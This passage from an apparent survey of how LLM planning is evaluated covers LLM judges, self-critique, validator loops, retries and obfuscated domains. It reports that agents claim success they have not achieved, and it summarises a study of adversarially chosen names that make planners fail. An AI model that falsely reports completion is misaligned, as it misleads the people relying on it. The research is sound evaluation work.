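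The success rate may change even when the same model judges the same results again. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same results from GPT-5.4 three times, on seven sets of 50 tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest success rate was 6.8 points on average and reached 12 points for meeting planning. A difference of a few points between two planners is weak evidence that one is better if repeated judging can produce a gap that large.

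LLM judges also miss errors in longer and less formal plans. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested four models as judges of household plans written by people. At least 98% of the errors that DeepSeek-R1 reported were real, but it found only 62% to 68% of the errors in the plans. At that rate, a plan with a single error would pass about a third of the time. The best combination of models found 90% of the errors.

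Judges do worst on agents that say they have finished when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how well judges separate these false successes from real ones, using AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing yields 0.5. On the tau2-bench test, none of five judges got above 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 0.64, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.57.

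The same study also used AppWorld, a test in which the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to other software. Some tasks required the agent to change data, but in the false successes it had only read data. As a judge of these runs, GPT-4o scored 0.39. When the researchers added a checklist stating that such a task can't be complete if the agent has only read data, it still scored only 0.54. A few lines of code could apply that rule without error. Most of the judges in these studies are models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current ones may well do better. But GPT-5's near-perfect score on PlanBench is no reason to assume that they do, because checking a short plan against rules in the prompt is much easier than finding out what an agent has done.

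## What changes when checking becomes part of solving

Most of the validators described so far ran after the model had finished. A validator can also help produce the plan, by rejecting a bad one so that the model tries again or by returning an error report for the next attempt. Every plan that a sound validator passes is still valid, but it is less clear how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the validator.

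A model can also check its own plan. In self-critique, it evaluates and revises the plan without outside help, so any improvement comes from the model itself. Researchers disagree about whether self-critique improves plans.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Self-critique rests on the hope that a model that writes many bad plans might still recognise them, because checking a plan takes less computation than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubt this. They argue that the difference in computation shouldn't matter if a model retrieves its answers instead of computing them.

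GPT-4 attempted 100 tasks in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. The other domains were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names for the actions and facts.

The self-critique loop ran for up to 15 rounds, with GPT-4 as the judge, as in the group's 2023 experiment. Each new prompt contained all the earlier answers and criticisms. The researchers then replaced the judge with a program (VAL for the planning tasks), which reported either just that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. Finally, they dropped the feedback and resent the original prompt until the program accepted an answer or they reached a limit of 15 or 25 attempts.

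| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program replies only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program reports all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, program checks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
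| Up to 25 fresh attempts, program checks | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no program | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse in three of the four domains. In Blocksworld it helped, by the same amount as in 2023. The researchers also measured how well GPT-4 judged answers in each domain:

| Domain | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
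|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 82.4% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The paper reports 71.8% accuracy for Blocksworld, but its count of 88 errors in 500 implies 82.4%. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. Its accuracy was 72%, lower than if it had rejected every answer. A loop with such a judge discards nearly every correct answer and keeps running.

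Still, the judge's errors don't fully explain the drop from 16% to 2%. If each new colouring had been as likely to be correct as the first, these error rates would have left the final score at about 13%. The later answers must have been worse, and GPT-4's criticism is a likely reason, since it mentioned links that didn't exist and often missed the real conflict.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the improvement from checking plans with a program comes mostly from having enough guesses and a sound check, and that the content of the feedback matters little. In three of the domains, 25 fresh attempts did beat every kind of feedback. Fresh attempts also take less computation, because a prompt that contains the whole history gets longer every round. But Blocksworld fits the conclusion less well. Reporting the first error gave 87% success there, compared with 60% for a bare "wrong", and on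 100 tasks that gap is too large to attribute to chance. Repeated attempts alone achieved about two thirds of the best improvement in Blocksworld, so the error reports seem to have supplied the rest.

The program also had to pick out the correct attempts. Taking the most common of 15 answers instead gave a 42% success rate in Blocksworld, hardly higher than for a single attempt.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro with stricter instructions

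Self-critique worked much better in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). On 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, the Google DeepMind team used it to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 89.3%. The team used VAL only to score the final plans.

The researchers gave the model the PDDL description of the task and 16 solved examples, and it wrote a plan. They then prompted it to take each action in turn, look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. This is essentially VAL's procedure carried out in text. If the model found an error, the plan and the critique went into the next prompt, for up to ten rounds. The best result also used eight worked critiques and a majority vote over five verdicts.

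The next table gives the results without voting. In Logistics, packages have to be delivered by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot has to cross rooms and find keys. The last column compares the gain from self-critique with the gain when VAL, rather than the model, checked the plans.

| Tasks | No critique | Self-critique | VAL as judge | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
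| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, harder tasks | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |

To find out what made the difference, the researchers removed parts of the critique prompt one after another and tested the model on 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks. About 56% of the model's first plans were valid.

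| Critique prompt | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Full instructions, eight worked critiques, five votes | 84.6% |
| No voting | 79.7% |
| Also no worked critiques | 79.5% |
| Also no PDDL rules for the actions | 74.4% |
| Also no three-step instructions for each action | 64.0% |
| Also no request to check each action | 57.5% |

Self-critique barely helped when the prompt made only a general request to verify the plan. Most of the gain came from telling the model to go through the actions one at a time. Voting added about five points, and the worked critiques made no measurable difference. The researchers had selected only worked critiques whose verdicts agreed with VAL, so a gain from them would have weakened the claim that the model had no outside help.

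The format of the tasks mattered too. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the critique templates from Stechly's study. On tasks described in English, self-critique raised the success rate from 18.5% to 19.2%, or from 20.3% to 29.7% with chain-of-thought prompting. On the same tasks in PDDL, it raised the rate from 40.3% to 47.3%, or from 39.2% to 65.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. The gains also varied by model. With the new prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve in Blocksworld. The team didn't test the original GPT-4, so it is hard to say how much better instructions would have helped it.

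Gemini's most common mistake as a judge was to accept a wrong plan, and it very rarely rejected a correct one. In graph colouring, GPT-4 usually made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. In the best Blocksworld result, 10.7% of the final plans were invalid, so Gemini approved a wrong plan in at most 10.7% of tasks. The share may be lower, since some tasks may have run out of rounds without an approval.

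In one example from the paper, the model's third plan reached the goal after six steps but then included a step to pick up a block that was not on the table. The critique correctly identified the illegal step and the missing fact. It didn't mention that the goal had already been reached and that deleting the last two steps would therefore have fixed the plan.

In Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique with voting solved 37.8% of the tasks, about the same as when VAL checked the plans, so a perfect judge would have made little difference. Gemini could recognise valid plans despite the misleading names, but for most tasks it never wrote one.

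These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Kambhampati's group that language models can't verify plans and so can't improve by criticising themselves. No outside program checked Gemini's plans while it worked, so 89.3% is the model's own success rate when given up to ten rounds. The researchers did supply the checking method, but a model that follows such a method correctly for whole plans is doing more than recognising good style, which was supposed to be all it could judge.

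### Which plans a transformer can learn to check

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer trained to check short plans can also check longer ones. They found that it depends on the domain.

They call a domain *well-formed* if every effect of an action really changes the state, so that no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Blocksworld, in the encoding given at the beginning, has this property. To find out whether a fact holds at some point in a plan, it is then enough to count:

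value = 1 if the fact was true at the start (otherwise 0) + number of actions that added it − number of actions that deleted it

The value is always 0 or 1, and the fact is true when it is 1. In the flawed three-block plan, "B is clear" starts at 1. Stacking A on B deletes that fact, leaving 0, so picking up B next is illegal. Transformers can learn to count over a text in a way that carries over to longer texts. Sarrof and colleagues prove that transformers can therefore learn to check well-formed plans, as well as plans in domains where actions never delete anything. The proof covers plans that are longer and involve more objects than those the model saw in training.

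The count goes wrong when actions can be redundant. Suppose one action puts red balls into a bag, even if it already has some, and another removes all the red balls. After two additions followed by one removal, the count is 1, but the bag has no red balls. The checker has to find the last action that affected the fact, and transformers tend not to learn to do this in a way that works on longer inputs. Actions whose effects depend on the current state cause a similar problem. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so the checker has to track whether the number of presses affecting each light was odd or even.

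The experimental results match the theorems. The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed domains and fell with length when actions could be redundant. In Lights Out with state-dependent effects, the models did no better than chance. When the researchers rewrote the puzzle as a well-formed domain, with separate actions for each combination of lights, the models checked the longer plans perfectly.

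So there is no general barrier to checking plans with a transformer, and many standard domains are among the easy ones. For example, 70% of the domains in the competition's 2023 learning track come with generators that produce only well-formed tasks. But the theorems assume an idealised training procedure, and the models had to give a verdict immediately after reading the plan. A model that writes out the state after every action can read the latest facts from its own text, which may be why Gemini's instructions helped so much.

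### The LLM-Modulo loop

A model that is good at checking still offers no guarantee. Kambhampati's group therefore wants a program to do it, in a design called LLM-Modulo. Kambhampati and colleagues describe the loop roughly as follows:

1. The user and the model fill in whatever is missing from the task description.
2. The model proposes a plan.
3. The model converts the plan into the formats that the various checkers, called critics, can read.
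4. The critics examine the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, as VAL does for PDDL plans. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may be language models themselves.
5. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the loop goes back to step 2.

People help write the formal rules once for each domain, and the model can draft these rules for them. But people stay out of the loop of generating and checking plans, where they might steer the model to the answer, as Clever Hans's questioners did with the horse.

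The system is sound if its hard critics are sound. Whether the system finds a plan depends on the model, because the critics can only reject or comment on the model's proposals. The controller can help by varying the prompts so that the model doesn't keep generating similar plans.

The group concedes that a classical planner can need orders of magnitude less computation on tasks it can handle. They see LLM-Modulo's advantage in tasks that nobody can state fully in a planner's language. On a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time with the best prompting methods. The group reports about six times the baseline performance after adding critics for things like the budget and the variety of sights, with a limit of ten rounds. That would still be only around 4%, so a sound system can fail most of the time.

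### Returning the error report

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the loop on classical planning tasks with GPT-4 and VAL. In each of three domains, they took 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed and gave it VAL's error reports for up to 15 rounds, a procedure known as back-prompting. The last column shows the estimated success rate for all tasks in the domain, counting those GPT-4 solved at the first attempt and assuming the 50 failures were typical.

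| Domain | Earlier failures solved | Average rounds when solved | Estimated rate for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 | 88% |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 | 74% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 | 14% |

The estimate for Blocksworld is close to the 87% that Stechly and colleagues later measured with reports of the first error. The back-prompting experiment wasn't compared with plain retries, so it can't show on its own how much the reports contributed.

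A validator can also step in before the model has finished. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for reasoning models. At intervals, a copy of the model reads the unfinished intermediate text and extracts the current state, such as the moves made so far in a maze. A program checks that state while the original model keeps writing. If the program finds a violation, the system discards everything after that point, inserts the error message and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, the system returns no solution.

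Checking along the way raised accuracy from 88.8% to 97.9% on mazes and from 74.8% to 85.3% on questions about maps, compared with checking only the final answer using the same validators and up to four attempts. On mazes, the error messages raised the chance of a correct answer by 32.6 percentage points. So the content of feedback mattered more here than in most of the GPT-4 tests, perhaps because the model got the message before it had built on its mistake.

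Their results for customer-service agents show how a validator can supply part of the answer. On telecom tasks, Qwen3-30B scored 32% without validators and 42% with validators derived from the company's written policy. The score rose to 71% when the researchers added rules they had found by studying recorded runs. One of these rules required a data top-up of exactly 2 GB, where the policy allowed up to 2 GB. The score reached 88% when a small model also worked out which actions each customer's request called for. An agent that receives this kind of feedback is learning what the test requires, so the later gains are at least partly the work of whoever wrote the rules.

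### A planner that repairs the plan

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from any draft and repairs its flaws until the plan is valid. For comparison, they started LPG from random plans of the same length and from empty plans.

| Domain | Search steps from an empty plan | From a random plan | From GPT-4's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
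| Logistics | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

All the repaired plans were valid because LPG is sound. Comparing GPT-4's drafts with random plans isolates what the model contributed, which a success rate for GPT-4 and LPG together would not. Starting from GPT-4's drafts considerably reduced the work LPG had to do in Blocksworld and Logistics, but with misleading names, the drafts were no better than an empty plan.

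Part of the saving in Blocksworld comes from drafts that were already valid. GPT-4 had solved about a third of these tasks, and LPG presumably needed no search steps for those. The flawed drafts would then have taken about 13.5 steps on average, not far below the 15.8 from an empty plan. In Logistics, only 14% of the drafts were valid, and the flawed ones would have taken about 60 steps, compared with 77.5 from an empty plan, so they seem to have been more useful there. The repaired plans were longer than those LPG made from scratch, with 10.8 actions instead of 8.5 in Blocksworld, probably because LPG kept some of GPT-4's unnecessary actions.

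### What retries can and can't do

If a model has a 35% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the retry formula from the first section gives it about a 99% chance of solving it within ten attempts (1 − 0.65^10), provided that a sound validator recognises the first success. But a model that solves half of the tasks 70% of the time and the other half never also averages 35%, and retries cannot raise its success rate above 50%.

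| Attempts | Every task has a 35% chance | Half have a 70% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 50.0% |

In general, the success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all tasks, where pᵢ is the model's chance of solving task i in one attempt. As k grows, this rate approaches the share of tasks the model has any chance of solving. The two columns have the same single-attempt rate and start to differ at the second attempt.

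GPT-4 solved far fewer tasks than the optimistic column predicts. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved practically every Blocksworld task within 15 tries. It solved 68%, and ten more tries added only four points. In graph colouring, the formula predicts 93% after 15 tries, but GPT-4 solved 40%. It apparently had little or no chance of solving many of the tasks on any attempt, so retrying helped little.

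A validator that sometimes accepts wrong plans lowers the ceiling further. Let p be the success rate per attempt, T the share of correct plans that the validator accepts and F the share of wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that repeated sampling then can't do better than

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

For p = 35% and GPT-4's error rates as a Blocksworld judge, this gives 71%, however many attempts the system makes. With a sound validator, F is zero and the formula gives 100%. The formula treats all tasks as equally hard, which makes a validator that accepts some wrong plans look better than it is. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined repeated attempts at programming tasks, using code tests as the validator. The easy tasks passed within a few attempts, so the later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.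 If wrong answers count against the system, the benefit of extra attempts soon shrinks and eventually becomes negative.

Asking a language-model judge several times and taking the majority doesn't always help either. If the judge accepts a particular wrong plan 60% of the time, a large vote will accept it almost every time. In one example in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, voting lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%, because the judge is already consistent about correct plans and voting only lets more wrong ones through. In another, where the judge is inconsistent about correct plans too, voting raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%. Gemini's judgments must have been the kind that voting improves.

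### Who earns the 99%

A rate of 99% after ten attempts means that the system will almost always deliver a valid plan, which is what matters to many users. The model itself still produces a valid plan in 35% of its attempts, and the validator recognises which ones are valid.

The value of this contribution depends on the number of attempts, because even random guessing eventually succeeds if a sound validator checks every guess. In a four-block task, a guesser that picks legal moves at random has at most 4,096 six-step sequences to choose from. If only one of them is valid, the guesser has a 99% chance of finding it within about 19,000 attempts, with VAL checking each one. If a model needs only ten attempts, its success is due mostly to the plans it proposes.

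Information theory offers a rough way to divide the credit between the model and the validator. Singling out one of 4,096 sequences takes 12 bits of information. A validator that picks one plan out of ten candidates supplies at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, of those bits, and the model has to supply the rest. Error reports add to the validator's share, although a report such as "B is not clear" contains only what the model could have worked out from the prompt. A rule that reveals the expected answer adds much more.

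We can judge the model from a combined system's success rate only if we also know the number of attempts, the kind of feedback and how a baseline such as random drafts performs. Without these, it is hard to answer Kambhampati's objection that the evaluator was responsible for the success. If the model does well against such a baseline, the objection is much weaker, even though a program approved every plan.

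### Validators as a training signal

A validator can also sort answers before the test, during training. Reasoning models are trained with rewards for answers that a program accepts, and in their paper on intermediate text, Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as an LLM-Modulo loop moved into the training phase. The original LLM-Modulo proposal includes a simpler variant, in which plans that pass the critics become examples for further training.

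*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's result directly as the reward. This avoids teaching the model to reproduce one solution when others are just as good, as training on reference plans does. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) also accepts any plan that VAL passes, unless the task has further requirements. If the task is to find a lowest-cost plan, the classical planner Fast Downward first computes the lowest cost, and the model's plan must match it. If the task is to complete a partial plan, the given actions must keep their exact positions.

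Errors in the formal rules do more damage in training than in a test. If a PDDL file left out the rule that a server must be idle before it powers off, VAL would accept plans that shut down busy servers, and a model rewarded for passing VAL would learn to write them.

What the model produces also matters. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), the model turns an English description into PDDL, and the planner Fast Downward then has 60 seconds to solve the result. The reward depends on whether the planner succeeds. Such a model may become very good at describing tasks, but the planner still does the search, both in training and afterwards. A solution shows only that the PDDL task can be solved, and the PDDL may still misstate the English description.

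When VAL is used to train a model to write plans, however, the credit for a new plan belongs to the trained model. During training, VAL only checked which of the model's own attempts worked and supplied no plans. At test time, the model writes its plans without feedback from VAL.

There is also some evidence that checking and solving are less separate abilities than the dispute assumes. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to verify their own answers to mathematics problems also became better at solving them. They matched models trained on solving, with much shorter answers. If planning works the same way, training on a validator's verdicts might teach a model something about why plans fail as well as which plans pass. The model might instead learn habits that happen to work in the training domains, and we couldn't tell which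 from success rates in those domains.

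## Whether success survives new names and new domains

A high success rate in familiar domains could come from a general planning method or from learned habits. To tell the two apart, researchers change a task in ways that should make learned habits fail but not a general method. The usual change is obfuscation, which replaces the task's meaningful names with misleading or random ones but keeps its logical structure.

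### Blocksworld in disguise

Kambhampati's group created the Mystery Blocksworld of the earlier tests by renaming every action and fact in ordinary Blocksworld. The slides for Kambhampati's talk *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024) set the two versions side by side. This is the action of picking up a block:

| | Ordinary form | Mystery form |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up x | attack x |
| Requires, then deletes | x is clear; x is on the table; the arm is empty | province x; planet x; harmony |
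| Adds | the arm holds x | pain x |

The other actions change in the same way. "Put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome", and "unstack" becomes "feast". The relation "x is on y" becomes "x craves y". In the three-block task from the first section, the goal is now that A craves B and B craves C. The valid plan is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, and overcome A from B. The flawed plan still fails at the step "attack B", but the missing fact is now called "province B", so a reader can no longer picture a covered block.

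A classical planner ignores what names mean. It checks whether the symbol an action requires occurs in the current state, so replacing "clear" with "province" throughout a task doesn't change the result. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran the classical planner Fast Downward on 600 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names, Mystery names and random strings. It solved all of them in every version, in about a quarter of a second each.

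Kambhampati and colleagues therefore argue that if a model's success falls when the names change, it is more likely to be retrieving plans than making them. On this view, obfuscation should ruin a language model's results. A model that works from the rules should keep most of its success, though it may lose some because the text is harder to read.

### The collapse of the early models

For the models of 2023 and 2024, the retrieval view was right. These are the numbers of tasks solved out of 600:

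| Model | Ordinary names, no example | Mystery names, no example | Mystery names, one solved example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 26 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote no Mystery plans because it refused the requests as harmful. Words like "attack" and "pain" probably triggered its safety training, so its refusals are not evidence of whether it can plan.

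People did much better. Kambhampati's slides describe a small study in which five people each tried one Mystery task, for $10 plus a $15 bonus if the plan worked. All five succeeded, but five people are too few to estimate the human success rate. In the group's earlier experiment with ordinary Blocksworld, 11 of 50 people wrote a plan with an illegal action. If 78% of people can solve a Mystery task, all five would still succeed 29% of the time. But chance can't explain the contrast with Claude 3 Opus, which failed all 600 times.

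To test whether GPT-4 failed only because it couldn't work out what the new names stood for, Valmeekam and colleagues added a translation of them back into Blocksworld terms to the prompt. GPT-4 then solved 10% of the tasks, compared with about 35% under the ordinary names. It could translate between formats, but it mostly failed when it had to translate and plan in the same task.

Success also falls as more names change. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, replacing more names with meaningless tokens each time. The model solved 27 tasks with no names replaced, 25 with a quarter replaced, then 19, then 15, and 16 with all of them replaced. The tasks' structure, including their shortest plans, stayed the same, so the names must account for most of the loss.

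Qwen still solved 40% of the fully disguised tasks, far more than Claude 3 Opus did, but its tasks were easier. They came from a pool in which half the tasks needed four steps or fewer, and about one in eight had a goal that was already met at the start. The new names were also meaningless rather than misleading.

### OpenAI's o1

The first reasoning model that Kambhampati's group tested, o1-preview, lost a lot under new names but didn't collapse. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, give these results for it and the smaller o1-mini, with no solved example in the prompt:

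| Tasks | o1-preview | o1-mini | Average time, o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, ordinary names | 98% | 57% | 40 seconds |
| Blocksworld, Mystery names | 53% | 19% | 83 seconds |
| Blocksworld, random strings | 37% | 3.5% | 111 seconds |
| Logistics, ordinary names | 94% | – | 84 seconds |
| Logistics, random strings | 52% | – | 167 seconds |

The researchers added the random strings because the Mystery words had been public since 2022, so a model might have learned in training what they stood for. But they also switched to a new prompt format with full PDDL descriptions, so the names may not account for all of the drop from 53% to 37%. The version of o1-preview they used also seemed to have a limit on reasoning tokens, which would lower its success rate most on the tasks that took it longest.

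The group called o1 an "approximate reasoner", unlike the approximate retrievers before it. So even the leading sceptics took the result as a sign of a different kind of model, though they were more guarded a year later. Longer tasks lowered o1-preview's success rate more than new names did. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, it solved 24%.

They also gave o1-preview 100 unsolvable tasks, made by adding an impossible condition to the goal. With ordinary names, the model called 27% of these impossible, wrote a full plan for 54% and gave an empty answer for the rest. It never called a solvable task impossible. When random strings replaced the names, it called 16% of the unsolvable tasks impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones, so its verdict was nearly worthless. Its ability to recognise impossible goals in ordinary Blocksworld therefore seems to have depended on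 the names.

### The 2026 benchmark without names

Corrêa and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark of 360 competition tasks with random strings in place of every action, fact and object name. Among the language models, the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost the smallest share of its successes:

| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
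| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three fewer tasks than the best planner, on a version of the test where GPT-4.1 had scored zero. These tasks are also much larger than the Blocksworld tasks that Claude 3 Opus failed, which had three to five blocks.

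A model could still recognise a renamed domain from its rules. In its intermediate text, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four.

| Domain | Recognised without names | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 |
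| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 |

Without names, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it didn't recognise, down from 141 to 134, and a net seven fewer in the four it did, down from 104 to 97. If it had needed to recognise a domain to recall a method for it, the losses should have been concentrated in the domains it didn't recognise. Each model had one attempt per task, and some of the smaller changes must be chance, since Gemini solved four more Transport tasks without names than with them.

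The intermediate text doesn't always show whether a model has recognized a domain. Gemini may have connected a lift full of passengers with similar problems from its training without naming the domain. But to make this connection from random strings, a model has to work out what the actions do, which takes more than matching familiar words.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) looks for such an understanding in the internal activity of reasoning models, using 300 four-block puzzles, each under 15 different sets of misleading names. The researchers averaged the internal patterns for the same action across the sets, which should cancel out whatever is specific to a particular name. The models still worked well when these averages replaced the patterns tied to one set of names, and the averages had the strongest effect on accuracy in new puzzles. This suggests that, as they reason,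 the models build up a representation of what an action does, whatever its name. But four-block puzzles are very small, so the result may not extend to tasks like those in the benchmark.

### Names chosen to do harm

Random names show how a model does under a typical disguise, and a hostile choice of names can do far more damage. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared ordinary names, random English words, and names selected because they made models fail. Besides small Blocksworld tasks, they used two easy tasks in a grid world: going to an object, and finding a key to unlock a door. A solver confirmed that every renamed task was still solvable. With a single attempt, the success rates were:

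| Task | Model | Ordinary names | Random words | Harmful names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The researchers report that harmful names can cut performance by over 70%. Losses were that large only on the door task, where both models lost about 83% of their successes. On the other tasks, losses ranged from 40% to 70%. In Blocksworld, the harmful names hurt o4-mini hardly more than random words did. The names also lowered the performance of two other open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b. The study didn't include Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5, so it doesn't show whether the models that did best with random strings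 would also do well with names like these.

Feedback during the task partly offset the drop in success. When R1 worked under the harmful names but took one action at a time and saw each result, it still reached the object 92% of the time and unlocked the door 53% of the time.

### Missing reasoning or harder reading

Obfuscation leaves the logic of a task unchanged but makes the description harder to read, so a drop in success could come from weak planning or from difficulty reading the description. Two further results from Obadinma and Zhu suggest that reading difficulty accounts for much of the drop.

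When asked to translate the harmful names back into ordinary ones, R1 recovered most of the meanings, even for the sets of names that had made it fail. It then solved most of the grid-world tasks when given them in its own translation. R1 could therefore decode the disguised tasks and plan solutions to them, but it often failed when it had to do both at once.

In the other method, the model only describes the task as an optimisation problem and writes the code, and a formal solver does the searching. On the door task, R1's success rate with this method fell from 98% to 3% under the harmful names. Names make no difference to a solver, so R1 must have described the task incorrectly.

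GPT-4's 10% success rate with a translation in the prompt may still reflect a reading problem, even though the translation should have removed it. GPT-4 had to convert each fact and action as it went along, while R1 got a description already rewritten in ordinary words. GPT-4 also failed to combine two things it could do separately.

Sceptics can fairly call this a weakness in reasoning, since following arbitrary rules requires keeping an unfamiliar meaning in mind while using it, and five people managed that with the Mystery names. But it is a different weakness from having no way to plan. A drop in success shows how much a model relied on the names, but not what it lacked without them. The longer reasoning times suggest that unfamiliar names also make the tasks harder to read. o1-preview took about twice as long on Mystery tasks as on ordinary ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used far more reasoning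 tokens on random strings, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

Success after names are replaced with random strings is stronger evidence about whether a model plans than failure is. The model can't use random strings to recall a plan from its training data, so if it still succeeds, it must be using the structure of the rules in some way.

### Domains the model has not seen

A model can use structure and still fail on structures it was not trained on. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (January 2026) describes fine-tuning a small model, Qwen-3-1.7B, on 40,000 tasks with plans from ten competition domains. Using VAL to check its plans, the researchers found that the model solved 82.9% of 1,000 new tasks from the same domains, but none of 500 tasks from two others, Rover and Briefcase.

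In another version, the researchers gradually replaced the meaningful names during training with arbitrary ones that changed from task to task. All the test tasks had arbitrary names. This model solved 71.4% of the new tasks in the ten familiar domains, including all of those in Blocksworld, but again none in Rover or Briefcase. So a model can do well without meaningful names and still have no method that works in new domains. That limits what the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues can show, because all eight of its domains come from a public competition.

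On the unseen domains, the small model's plans had the right format and rarely broke a precondition, but they went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. In the earlier tests, by contrast, most invalid plans contained illegal actions. The small model had apparently learned to follow unfamiliar rules, but not to use them to reach the goal.

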